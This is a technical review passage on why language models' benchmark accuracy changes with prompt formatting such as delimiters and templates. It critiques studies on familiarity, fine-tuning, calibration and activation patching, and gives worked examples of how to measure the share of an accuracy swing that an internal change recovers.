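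Gonen and colleagues used their finding to choose prompts. The three with the lowest perplexity raised average accuracy over the handwritten prompts by 1.8 points for OPT 175B and 2.3 points for Bloom. Results on individual tasks ranged from a gain of 10 points to a loss of 12.5.

These prompts differed in wording, so the study provides little evidence about separators or spacing. Its closest evidence on formatting comes from a translation task, where prompts with quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and gave the right translation a higher probability. But many of these prompts end with an opening quotation mark, which signals that a single word should follow. That cue could help regardless of how familiar the format is.

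Perplexity is also insensitive to delimiters because they make up so little of a prompt. Suppose a 500-token prompt uses an unusual delimiter five times, and each has a log probability 8 lower than a line break would have. The average log probability then falls by 5 × 8/500, or 0.08, and the perplexity rises by about 8 percent. For one of Gonen and colleagues' tasks, finding a word's opposite, the five best-ranked prompts differ in perplexity by 9 percent. The probability of the delimiter at the end of an example would be a more sensitive measure.

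### How often delimiters occur in training data

Su and colleagues did not measure these probabilities, but they counted the delimiters in the data that the Allen Institute for AI used to fine-tune OLMo 2. Line breaks made up 67.48 percent of them. Line breaks also gave some of the highest accuracy in their results, which seems to support the familiarity explanation.

The exclamation mark fits the familiarity explanation less well. In the 12 combinations of four open models and three benchmarks, it gave the highest accuracy six times and the line break four times, yet the exclamation mark does not appear in the count. Its absence does not show that it is rare in the data, because the count covers only five characters, whose shares add up to 100 percent, and also leaves out the comma, which must occur in the data.

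Among the characters that do appear in the count, "<" and ">" have almost equal shares, 7.8 and 7.9 percent. On MMLU, however, Gemma-2-9B scored 45.2 percent with "<" and 36.9 percent with ">", while Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.1 percent with "<" and 54.1 percent with ">". The semicolon has a share of only 0.8 percent, but Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B scored higher with it than with "<" or ">".

Similarly, how common a punctuation mark is in ordinary English did not reliably predict accuracy. Periods and commas are far more common than exclamation marks, but Llama-3.1-70B scored about 73 percent on MMLU with a period or a comma and 80 percent with an exclamation mark. It scored 66 percent with a question mark, which also ends sentences.

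The overall frequency of a character is thus a poor predictor of how well it works as a delimiter. It could still matter how often the character separates complete items, such as questions or paragraphs, as line breaks often do and commas rarely do. Su and colleagues' count can't show whether this matters because it doesn't distinguish between uses of a character. The count also covers only fine-tuning data, which is a small part of a model's training data, and it comes from a model they didn't test.

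### Naming the delimiter in the prompt

If a rare delimiter lowers accuracy because the model doesn't recognize it as a separator, telling the model should help. Su and colleagues added a line to the start of the prompt saying which character separated the examples. They left out Gemma-2-9B because it has no system prompt. The table gives the mean accuracy over all 30 delimiters and the spread between the best and worst, which we calculated from the detailed results.

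| Benchmark | Model | Mean, unnamed | Mean, named | Spread, unnamed | Spread, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8% | 42.7% | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% | 63.9% | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7% | 76.5% | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9% | 57.8% | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7% | 83.1% | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 52.2% | 77.8% | 40.0 | 17.9 |
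| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 49.2% | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 51.5% | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-70B | 68.7% | 70.2% | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The paper's summary of these means contains two errors for MMLU. It swaps the labels for prompts with and without the extra line, so naming the delimiter appears to lower accuracy. It also swaps the gains of the two smaller models. The correct gains are 14.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The table above uses the corrected MMLU spread of 25.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

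Adding a line that names the delimiter raised mean accuracy in all nine cases. Su and colleagues conclude that this consistently makes models more robust, but the spread across delimiters fell in only five cases and rose in the other four. On MMLU it hardly changed for either Llama model. It rose most for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, where the extra line raised accuracy with some delimiters but not others. Without the line, the model scored below 37 percent with 28 of the 30 delimiters. With it, "%" reached 74 percent while "\_" stayed at 28 percent.

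The largest gains may have little to do with naming the delimiter. According to the published settings, the MMLU prompts already began with an introductory sentence, which Su and colleagues replaced with one that names the delimiter. On the other two benchmarks, they added an introduction where there had been none. On CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with a line break as the delimiter rose from 51 to 73 percent, even though a line break needs little explanation. Testing an introduction that does not mention the delimiter would show how much of this gain comes from having an introduction at all.

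The line break gained less than the average delimiter in eight of the nine cases. This favors the familiarity explanation, since we would expect a smaller gain if the model already recognized the line break as a separator. But the line break also started with an above-average score in those cases, which left less room for improvement.

### Fine-tuning on varied formats

Further training is a more direct test because it can make a rare format common. Su and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. They trained one copy on ordinary data and the other on data in which randomly chosen delimiters replaced the line break in the chat template (the text that marks the turns of a conversation).

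| Benchmark | Mean, ordinary | Mean, random delimiters | Spread, ordinary | Spread, random delimiters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.4% | 55.3% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.4% | 47.2% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.9% | 72.8% | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Training on random delimiters did not consistently reduce the spread, but the spread was already close to zero. The spread before fine-tuning is unknown, so the model may never have been sensitive to delimiters. If ordinary fine-tuning removed a sensitivity, that would count against the familiarity explanation, because the model would have become robust to delimiters that its training had not specifically introduced as separators.

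The training also varied the wrong delimiter. It changed the character in the chat template, while the test changed the character between solved examples. Su and colleagues suspect that the training failed because its data contained no prompts with solved examples.

Seleznyov and colleagues came closer to testing familiarity with the format itself. They fine-tuned eight models with LoRA on data in many formats and tested them in formats built from the same separators, casings and option styles. If unfamiliarity had caused the spread in accuracy across formats, this training should have reduced it. Compared with ordinary few-shot prompts, the spread fell significantly in one model, rose in one and did not change significantly in the other six. Average accuracy rose considerably, probably because the training data included correct answers. Adding a penalty for answering differently in different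 formats made both spread and accuracy worse than training on the varied data alone.

These results weaken the familiarity explanation but don't rule it out, because brief fine-tuning on a small dataset may not undo what a model learned from trillions of training tokens.

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained models on more varied material and found larger benefits. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets with new kinds of tasks. Their templates differ in wording and structure, which is a much bigger change than a new separator. They scored the outputs with Rouge-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's word sequence appears in the output, on a scale from 0 to 1.

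Llama-3.2-1B averaged 0.210 on the worst template when trained with one template per dataset, and 0.363 when trained with several templates per dataset but only one in each batch. The same change raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 0.308 to 0.449. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, several of the methods with varied templates lowered the worst score. Even after the best training, the gap between the best and worst templates was 40 to 57 percent of performance.

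Rouge-L scores an answer by its overlap with a reference text, so part of the improvement may come from models learning to answer in the expected form. Exposure to many templates seems to help small models, but most of the problem remains.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested a method that trains the model to give different versions of a prompt similar hidden states. The hidden states became more similar at the tokens of the correct answer, where the method was applied during training. Most of the effect disappeared at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. The method was rarely better than training on varied templates, so making hidden states more similar at one set of positions evidently doesn't make a model robust.

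### Correcting the output or mixing the examples

Some methods reduce the spread without any training. The most successful one in Seleznyov and colleagues' comparison is Batch Calibration, which corrects a model's general preference for certain answers. It averages the log probability of each answer over a batch of $B$ questions and subtracts this average from the answer's score on each question:

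$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_{y} \left[\log P(y \mid x_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \log P(y \mid x_j)\right]$$

Suppose a format makes the model favor "no". On one question, "yes" has a log probability of −1.0 and "no" has −0.5, so the model answers "no". Subtracting the batch averages, −1.5 for "yes" and −0.4 for "no", gives corrected scores of +0.5 and −0.1. The answer changes to "yes" because the model favored "no" less on this question than it did on average.

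Batch Calibration significantly reduced the spread in six of the eight models and raised average accuracy in all eight. The correction leaves the format just as unfamiliar and the model's internal computation unchanged, so much of the loss must be a shift toward certain answers that is similar for all questions. The accuracies far below chance in Sclar and colleagues' study also suggested a constant preference for wrong labels. These results do not show whether unfamiliarity caused the preference.

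Batch Calibration assumes that the answers are fairly evenly distributed. When Seleznyov and colleagues changed the data so that one answer was right 90 percent of the time, its performance relative to the other methods dropped the most, because it treats the model's preference for that answer as an error even when the preference is justified.

Averaging a model's probabilities over several formats reduced the spread in four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, since a single bad format can distort the average. A majority vote avoids this problem, and on ten tasks it reduced the average spread from 4.5 to 2.8 points in DeepSeek V3 and from 3.2 to 1.8 points in GPT-4.1. Voting cancels errors that occur in only a few formats, whatever their cause, so these gains don't show whether unfamiliar formats explain the losses.

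*Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles* (Ngweta, Kate and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompting method called Mixture of Formats. The method gives each of the five solved examples in a prompt a different format and asks the model to rewrite each example in yet another one. Few training texts can look like this. If models simply worked best with familiar prompts, the mixture should do worse than a prompt in one consistent format.

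It often did better. These are the results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with the lowest and highest accuracy over ten prompts of each kind:

| Task | One format | Mixed formats |
|---|---|---|
| 280 | 81.1–86.0% | 88.0–90.0% |
| 317 | 13.9–22.9% | 71.2–79.5% |
| 1347 | 24.8–52.4% | 46.4–53.5% |
| 1612 | 62.4–83.9% | 78.7–85.1% |
| 1502 | 44.3–66.6% | 47.9–63.9% |
| 161 | 47.2–50.7% | 47.5–51.2% |

The spread fell in five of these six tasks, but in task 317 it fell only from 9.0 to 8.3 points, while accuracy rose by about 60 points. That accuracy gain probably came more from the form of the answers than from their content, because Ngweta and colleagues scored generated text and the much smaller Llama-2-13B reached 56 percent with ordinary prompts.

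Across four models and five tasks, the method raised mean accuracy in 12 of 20 cases and lowered it in eight. Ngweta and colleagues didn't test the mixed examples without the request to rewrite them, so either part could be responsible for the changes in accuracy. Still, the gains show that a strange prompt can work well, perhaps because varied examples show which parts of the format don't matter.

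### How familiarity and internal mechanisms fit together

An unfamiliar format and a failure in the model's internal mechanisms can both explain the same error, because training produces those mechanisms. Suppose a model mostly saw line breaks between examples in training, and some of its attention heads learned to gather each example's content there. If ")" replaces the line break, these heads gather less content because they weren't trained enough on that format, and accuracy falls as a result.

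Activation patching can't refute the familiarity explanation. If copying the line break's hidden states into the prompt with the less accurate format recovers all of the lost accuracy, this shows where the loss occurs but not why. The model may compute good states at line breaks only because it saw so many of them in training.

Sadrieh and Štefánik's measurements suggest how training could produce mechanisms that depend on the format. They computed the parameter updates that different templates would cause and compared their directions. The updates agreed only in part, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, and their signs conflicted for 57 to 64 percent of the parameters. The conflict was strongest in the earliest layers.

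The second figure makes the differences between templates look larger than they are. If two updates have a similarity of 0.54 and their entries are normally distributed, their signs differ for only about 32 percent of the parameters. The reported share therefore probably includes every parameter for which the update from any one of several templates differs in sign from the rest. Training on different templates seems to change the model in partly shared and partly separate ways, with the greatest differences in the layers that first process the format's tokens.

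But how often a format occurred in training can't fully explain the losses. LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B share a training recipe, yet in Sclar and colleagues' study, the format that worked better for one model also worked better for the other only a little more often than chance. Any difference that isn't noise must come from what the two models learned differently from similar data.

An experiment could separate the effect of exposure to a format from that of general practice with few-shot prompts. Llama-3.1-8B would be a good candidate because it scored 52 percent on MMLU with line breaks between examples but 34 percent with "&" and 35 percent with "=". A researcher could fine-tune one copy on few-shot prompts with "&" between examples and another on the same prompts with line breaks, then test both copies with all three delimiters. If only the first copy improves with "&", and neither improves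 with "=", exposure to the specific delimiter matters. If both copies improve equally with "&" and "=", they have learned to handle few-shot prompts in general. If the first copy still scores poorly with "&" after thousands of examples, lack of exposure is unlikely to be the main cause.

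## Measuring how much of a swing an internal change explains

Suppose a new separator lowers accuracy by 20 points and also changes a model's hidden states. The size of the internal change doesn't tell us how many of the 20 points it caused. Several studies have still compared the size of internal changes with the size of accuracy changes, which is a reasonable first step because it doesn't require intervening in the model.

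### Recognizing the format in the final hidden state

Sclar and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B on 31 tasks, using 1,000 questions per task in each of ten formats. For each prompt, they kept the final layer's hidden state just before the model generated its first token. They reduced these 4,096-entry vectors to their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. A classifier given only the first 100 components identified the format of unseen questions with at least 98 percent accuracy in every task, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

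The last token of the prompt is often part of the format, such as a colon or a hyphen, and the final hidden state can easily retain information about that token. A classifier can use this information to identify the format even if the information has no effect on the model's answer.

The first two components are more informative, because if they are enough to tell the formats apart, format accounts for much of the variation in the hidden states compared with the differences between questions. Sclar and colleagues found that the classifier's accuracy on two components had a correlation with the spread in task accuracy of 0.424 with one solved example and 0.555 with five.

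If we assume a linear relationship, squaring these correlations shows that separability accounts for 18 and 31 percent of the variance in spread between tasks. Separability therefore helps predict which tasks have large spreads, but these percentages don't apply to the swing on any one task. If a task has a spread of 40 points, for example, we can't conclude that 18 percent of it, or about 7 points, comes from the separation of the hidden states.

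The correlations are also imprecise. With 31 independent tasks, the 95 percent confidence intervals would run from about 0.08 to 0.68 for the first and from 0.25 to 0.76 for the second, so the difference between them may be due to chance. Sclar and colleagues report a p-value of 0.000008 for the first correlation, but a correlation of that size would need about 100 independent data points to reach that value. With 31, the p-value would be about 0.02. They may have counted several results per task, which are unlikely to be independent.

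The scoring rule could also explain the correlation. This analysis computes spreads with exact prefix matching, which also counts invalid outputs as errors. The final hidden state determines the next token, so a format that makes the model start with "The" will have a clearly different final state and a low score. Repeating the analysis with probability ranking would show how much of the correlation remains when every answer is valid.

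### A bound on the change in log probability

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derive a mathematical link between hidden states and outputs. They take two prompts with the same meaning and compare their hidden states at one layer, $h_0$ and $h_1$. The rest of the network is a function that turns such a state into the log probability of the right answer $y$. For a small difference $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates this function by a straight line:

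$$\log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log P(y \mid h_0) \cdot \Delta h$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ lists how fast the log probability changes with each entry of the hidden state. A dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives an upper bound on the right-hand side:

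$$\left|\nabla_h \log P(y \mid h_0) \cdot \Delta h\right| \le \left\|\nabla_h \log P(y \mid h_0)\right\| \cdot \left\|\Delta h\right\|$$

In an invented example with two dimensions, the gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and the hidden state moves by (2, −1). The log probability changes by 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. The two vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 2.24, so the bound is their product, 1.12, which is more than five times the change.

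In a real model, the bound can be much looser. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. If a format moved the hidden state in a random direction, the bound would typically be around 80 times the first-order change. A high bound therefore doesn't imply a large change in the output.

*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) adds learned vectors in front of a prompt to change a model's judgment of syllogisms. Random vectors of the same length changed the scores of the competing answers much less than the learned ones, which shows that the effect depends heavily on the vectors' direction.

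Liu and Chu computed the bound for 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, on ARC-Challenge, the distance between the hidden states of two equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank too little to offset this growth, so the bound rose. They conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, while an image classifier they trained pulled pictures of the same class together through most of its layers.

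The language model's distances can't be compared directly with the image classifier's. Liu and Chu scaled every classifier vector to length 1, which limits distances to 2, but a distance of 70 shows that they did not scale the language model's vectors. If two hidden states double in length while the angle between them stays the same, the distance between them also doubles. Much of the growth in distance may therefore come from hidden states getting longer as each layer adds to them. When Li and colleagues compared the directions of hidden states for reformatted program code, most pairs became more similar in the middle layers.

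The approximation also requires $\Delta h$ to be small, because the remainder grows with the square of its size. Liu and Chu acknowledge that approximating such a complex function with a straight line may introduce errors.

Liu and Chu then compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of sensitivity. For each question, the score is the share of template pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. If a model answers a question correctly in 9 of 12 templates, 27 of the 66 pairs differ and the score is 0.41. Within each model series, models with a higher average bound also had a higher score. Liu and Chu call the correlation strong, but they give no coefficient where they discuss it, and each series contains only two or three models.

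### Templates, questions and the answer's logit

Liu and Chu also asked whether the template or the question influences the output more. They predicted the next token's logit from the two factors and calculated how much of the logit's variance each explained. In nine of the 11 models, the template explained significantly more than the question.

The templates differ in more than format, so this may not mean that formatting matters more than content. Some end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option or after an instruction. A letter is a more likely next token after "Answer:" than after a full sentence, so the template can raise or lower the logits of all letters together.

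A change of template can shift logits enough to account for most of their variance without changing any answer. Suppose the right letter's logit is about 20 in one template and 12 in another, and varies by only 2 between questions. The template then explains most of the variance in that logit. If the wrong letters' logits also fall by 8, choosing the most probable letter gives the same accuracy with both templates.

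*Brittlebench* (2026) applies a similar division to performance, separating variation due to task difficulty from variation due to the prompt. This method measures the right quantity, but it can't show which part of the model is responsible.

Liu and Chu went beyond correlation by intervening on the model's hidden state. They ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with that of an equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, on ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the right answer originally differed between the two prompts by 2.49 on average, a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, or by 33 percent. Replacing it halfway through reduced the difference to 1.06, or by 57 percent, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, or by 71 percent.

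If they had replaced the states of all tokens, the rest of the computation would have been identical to that of the second prompt, and the difference would have been 0. They probably replaced only the last token's state, which the first prompt's other tokens could still affect in later layers. If so, the trend across layers doesn't reveal the cause either, because the other tokens have less effect on the last token when fewer layers remain, and after the final layer the difference must be 0 whatever caused it.

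The result is the share of a difference in log probability that the internal change explains, not the share of a swing in accuracy. Reducing the difference from 2.49 to 0.73 corrects the answer only if the remaining 0.73 is too small to put a wrong option first.

### Breaking the output into interactions between words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, divide a model's output among combinations of words. Their output score is $v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer. They mask some of the words in the question and options, leave the template unchanged, and record the score for every possible set of visible words. The interaction of a set $S$ is

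$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |S'|}\, v(S')$$

In an invented example with two words, "lay" and "eggs", the score is −1 with both masked, −0.8 with only "lay" visible, −0.5 with only "eggs" visible, and 0.6 with both visible. Alone, "lay" contributes 0.2 and "eggs" contributes 0.5. Their interaction, the part of the score that appears only when both words are present, is 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.9. Adding these three contributions to the starting value of −1 gives the full score of 0.6.

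To compare two templates, Qin and colleagues select the interactions that are strong in at least one of them. For each interaction, they divide the difference between its values under the two templates by the average of the values' absolute sizes. They then average the results across interactions. The score is 0 if nothing changes. An interaction that changes sign always counts as 2, the maximum, even if one of its values is close to 0.

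They tested 50 open models on ARC and MMLU with five templates that differed only in details such as casing and separators. The scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the most stable model, to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest score corresponds to a change by a factor of about 4.5 in an interaction that keeps its sign.

Instruction-tuned models almost always scored lower than their base versions, and larger models scored lower than smaller ones in the same series. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, scored lower than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through selected parts of the network. Solved examples lowered the score, and the first example usually lowered it the most. In all four comparisons, most of the improvement came from interactions between small numbers of words, which were already the most stable.

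Large interactions may be unstable partly because they combine more scores. An interaction of two words combines four scores, while one of eight words combines 256. If masking adds an independent error of the same size to each score, the error in the eight-word interaction is eight times as large as in the two-word one.

Interactions can be unstable without changing a model's answer, because changes with opposite effects can cancel and leave the total almost the same. When the answer changed between two templates, about half of the strong interactions changed sign and only 3 to 7 percent stayed similar. Most strong interactions were also unstable when the answer stayed the same.

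Qin and colleagues describe interactions as the model's internal logic, but their method uses only the model's outputs for masked prompts, not its hidden states or attention heads. The interactions' contributions add up to the output score by definition, so changes in them account for all of the difference between two templates in any model. These changes show which combinations of words affect the output differently under the two templates, but not what inside the network causes this.

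This measure mostly misses a constant preference for one letter. Such a preference affects the score even when all words are masked, so it is part of the starting value rather than an interaction between words. This is a serious omission for explaining accuracy, because Batch Calibration reduced the spread in most models by correcting such preferences.

### Choosing formats and questions before patching

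Using the same data to find a swing and to explain it can introduce error into a causal estimate before anyone copies an activation.

Suppose a researcher tests ten formats on 100 questions and chooses the best and the worst for patching. If 15 percent of answers change in correctness between any two formats, sampling noise alone would produce a gap of about 8 points between the best and worst of ten equally good formats. A patch may well close this gap, because it is real for those 100 questions, but the recovered share would then reflect only which questions happened to be sampled. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the two formats in advance or on separate questions.

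The same applies to choosing what to patch. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 heads, and the one that scores best on a small sample will look better than it is. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) therefore used 100 prompts per setting to find important neurons and another 100 to test them.

Choosing the questions is harder. Wiegreffe and colleagues used pairs of prompts with different right answers and required the model to get both right. In a format comparison, both prompts have the same right answer, and the questions needed are those the model gets right in one format and wrong in the other.

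Testing a patch only on questions the model gets right in the good format but wrong in the poor one is misleading, because it misses the correct answers the patch spoils. In an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions, the model answers 250 correctly only in the good format and 100 correctly only in the poor one, so the gap is 15 points. A patch into the poor format corrects 150 of the 250 failures, or 60 percent, but spoils 90 answers that were right. Accuracy therefore rises by only 6 points, a recovered share of 0.4.

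Such losses are likely in practice, because the best template differs from question to question. Sadrieh argues that this is why choosing or reweighting templates can't eliminate the sensitivity. A patch that makes the poor format behave more like the good one will also copy some of the good format's errors, so the test should include every question.

### Matching tokens and testing both directions

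*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* aligns prompts of different lengths by matching prompt tokens with the same content, and it leaves the added vectors unpatched. The same rule works for a format change that adds tokens. For example, "Oxide" in one prompt is matched to "Oxide" in the other, even if it comes three positions later. An extra piece of a split field marker has no counterpart, so it stays unpatched.

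Naganna and colleagues average activations over prompts of different lengths by counting positions from the end of each prompt. This always aligns the last tokens with each other, but earlier tokens at the same distance from the end may be unrelated.

*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* also omits the model's last block because patching the answer token there nearly copies the other run's output.

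Patching from the good format into the poor one should be paired with patching in the reverse direction. Suppose accuracy is 80 percent in the good format and 50 percent in the poor one. Copying an attention head's output from the good run into the poor run raises accuracy to 65 percent, which recovers half the gap. Copying it from the poor run into the good run lowers accuracy only to 76 percent, or 13 percent of the gap. Reporting only the first figure would overstate the head's importance, because the good run largely keeps its accuracy without the head's good output.

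### Controls with random heads and other questions

Copying any activation disturbs the model, which can correct a close decision by chance. The simplest control is to patch the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. If 8 random heads recover 5 points of accuracy and 8 selected heads recover 6, selecting the heads accounts for only 1 of the 6 points.

A second control patches in activations from a different question asked in the good format. Suppose the right answer to the silicon item is D and the right answer to the other question is B. If the patched model outputs B, the activations carried the other question's answer. If it outputs D, they carried something about the format or task that helps with any question.

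In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) used both controls but varied the number of solved examples instead of the format. Gemma 2-2B had to complete patterns of three arbitrary words in which the third repeats the first. It got 17 percent right with one example and 99 percent with ten. Copying the outputs of three groups of heads from the ten-example run into the one-example run raised accuracy to 88 percent, a recovered share of 0.87.

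The last group, which retrieves the word to output, reached 67 percent accuracy by itself, a share of 0.61, but much of that share could come from transferring the answer. In Llama 3.1-8B, copying the outputs of the group that works out the rule raised accuracy to 83 percent, whether the other prompt used the same words or had none in common. When the prompts shared no words, the copied activations can't have contained the answer. In Gemma, prompts with different words produced about two thirds of the effect.

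Naganna and colleagues included similar controls when they compared arithmetic problems written as symbols, Python code and word problems. They looked for operand pairs that a Llama 3 model solved in one version but not in another. Copying the activations of a set of neurons at the last token from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. They infer that the failures come from different activations in a shared mechanism rather than from separate mechanisms for each version.

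The high figure doesn't show where the failure begins. The neurons are in the second half of the network, where a simple classifier can already read the answer from the last token's hidden state. Copying their activations can therefore insert the finished answer, even if the model misread the word problem much earlier. Naganna and colleagues also tried activations from other operand pairs and random neurons, which are the right comparisons for checking this possibility.

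Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) show in *Confidence Without Cause* that the choice of control can change the interpretation considerably. They added irrelevant numbers to physics problems, such as the torque of a separate machine, and measured how far the log probability of the right answer fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then disabled or replaced the outputs of selected heads. The table gives the average recovery on 20 problems with large drops, where 1 means the drop disappears.

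| Intervention | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Disable four heads in layer 16 | 1.870 |
| Disable only head 11 | 1.848 |
| Random changes of equal size | 0.021 |
| Disable the same heads in another layer | 0.374 |
| Insert activations from an unrelated problem | −0.037 |
| Insert activations from a problem with the same answer | 0.405 |
| Insert activations from a problem whose irrelevant number does no harm | 0.590 |

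Changing the four heads looks about 90 times as effective as making random changes, but in the stricter controls, other interventions produce up to a third of the effect. Mishra and colleagues also checked 40 other problems for damage, and accuracy rose only slightly, from 70.0 to 71.3 percent.

A recovery of 1.87 means that disabling the heads overcorrected, so the model became more confident with the distracting number than with the original one. It does not mean that the heads explain 187 percent of the drop. Mishra and colleagues also give an average of 0.969 with every problem's value capped at 1, but the cap makes an overcorrection look like a perfect repair. A value of 1.8 is as far from the normal output as a value of 0.2, so a report should include the uncapped values too.

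### Why recovered shares do not add up

The shares of a swing recovered by patching different components can overlap, because components often lie on the same path. If a delimiter token holds information about an example and a later attention head uses it, patching either one can restore the same points of accuracy.

Suppose the gap is 20 points, and patching head A recovers 12 of them, patching head B recovers 10, and patching both recovers 16. The heads' individual shares of the gap are 60 and 50 percent, which add up to 110 percent, while their joint share is 80 percent. The overlap is 12 + 10 − 16, or 6 points. This is the same calculation as for an interaction between two words, with the sign reversed.

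A researcher can divide the 16 points fairly by averaging each head's contribution over the two possible patching orders. Head A adds 12 points if it is patched first and 6 if it is patched second, for an average of 9. Head B adds 10 points if first and 4 if second, for an average of 7. This average is called the Shapley value. It depends on which components the researcher includes, and ten components have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

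Subtracting one head's effect from the total is no safer than adding up the effects of separate heads. Mishra and colleagues note that head 11 leaves only 0.022 of the total effect for the other three heads. That is how much those heads add once head 11 is disabled, but disabling them while head 11 still worked might have had a larger effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* makes a related comparison between patching five neighboring layers together and adding up the effects of patching each one alone.

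### From the reported swing to the recovered share

Part of a reported accuracy swing may come from how answers are scored, so even a well-controlled recovered share can be a fraction of the wrong total. The following example is invented.

A model scores 80 percent in one format and 50 percent in another under text matching, a swing of 30 points. When a judge model grades the same outputs, the scores are 82 and 64 percent, a swing of 18 points. The other 12 points came from correct answers that the text-matching rule rejected. A researcher then copies the delimiter states from the good format into the poor one, and accuracy under the judge rises from 64 to 73 percent.

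| Part of the swing | Points | Share of reported swing | Share of internal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappears under the judge | 12 | 40% | – |
| Restored by the patch | 9 | 30% | 50% |
| Still unexplained | 9 | 30% | 50% |

The delimiter states explain half of the internal gap but only 30 percent of the reported swing. Both figures are correct, so a paper that gives only one should state which total it uses.

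The judge has to grade the patched outputs too. If accuracy under text matching rose from 50 to 65 percent after the patch, the recovered share would also be 0.5, but some of the 15 points might come from answers that were already correct and are now worded in a way the matching rule accepts. In those cases, the patch would have changed the model's wording, which is a real effect on the output, but would not have improved its choice of answer.

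The recovered share is also subject to sampling error. If the benchmark has 1,000 questions, switching formats changes whether the answer is correct on 30 percent of them, and the patch does so on 15 percent, then the standard errors are about 1.6 points for the 18-point gap and 1.2 points for the 9-point gain. Treating these errors as independent gives a 95 percent interval for the recovered share of about 0.34 to 0.66. With 100 questions, the interval would run from about 0 to 1. The errors are actually correlated, because both differences use the same unpatched run in the poor format. Resampling the questions many times and recalculating the share each time accounts for this correlation.

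The 9 unexplained points could still come from the same mechanism. The patch may have missed a position or layer where the delimiters also matter, or the copied states may not fit well with the rest of the poor run.

### The closest published measurements

A short literature search found no study that reports what share of accuracy is recovered when the separator, spacing, field-name casing or delimiter changes on a standard benchmark. Several studies make similar measurements for other changes.

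In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) replaced the names in 341 problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and rewrote the numbers in another 336, for example changing "$5" to "5 dollars". For each model, they took 60 problems that it solved only in the original version and copied hidden states from the successful run into the failed one at the positions where the two prompts differed. In a separate test, they set the output of one feed-forward block at a time to zero.

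| Model | Solved only in original version | Restored by copying states | Restored by zeroing a feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the failures are localized in Llama and spread over many layers in the other two models. The last column makes this doubtful. It includes a problem if zeroing the block in any one layer restores the right answer, so each problem has up to 32 opportunities to be restored by chance. In Qwen, zeroing restored the right answer to almost half of the problems, while copying states from the successful run restored none. Many of the failures may therefore be close decisions that almost any disturbance can reverse.

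The zero for copied states is also suspicious because a patch in the earliest layers should nearly recreate the original prompt, since it replaces the altered words before the model has done much with them. If it restores nothing, the positions may not have matched, or the patch may not have covered the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The test also included only problems that the model got wrong in the altered version, so the recovery rates don't account for correct answers that the patch would have made wrong.

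*Lost in Reordering* restored the most answers by patching the tokens that link a quantity to the thing it counts, and its patches worked mainly between layers 5 and 25. Those tokens carry the content of a question, so the result provides little evidence about delimiters.

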